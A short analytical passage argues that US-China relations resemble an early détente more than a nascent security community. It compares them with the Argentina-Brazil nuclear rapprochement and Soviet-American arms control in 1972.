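The case for calling the United States and China a nascent security community is stronger than the Taiwan evidence suggests. Adler and Barnett's first phase requires neither trust nor an intention to form a community. Washington and Beijing have opened a dialogue, promised a channel and agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call strategic stability, and their leaders expect to meet four times in one year. The early steps of pairs that did form security communities looked no more impressive. In 1980 Argentina and Brazil exchanged some uranium and tubing while their armies were still planning for war with each other.

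But this reading would also count the Soviet-American relationship of 1972 as a nascent security community, which it was not. By then the two countries had a hotline, an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea and limits on their missiles that satellites could check. That is more than Washington and Beijing have. Brazil, by contrast, had accepted limits on its dam at Itaipú before it began exchanges with Argentina over their nuclear programs. Neither the United States nor China has yet given up anything that an aggressive state would have kept, so their relationship is closer to an early détente than to a nascent security community.

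That judgement could soon prove wrong. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan. If the two armed forces sign their memorandum and keep answering each other's calls after the next sale, they will have stayed in contact through the kind of dispute that stopped the 2024 talks.
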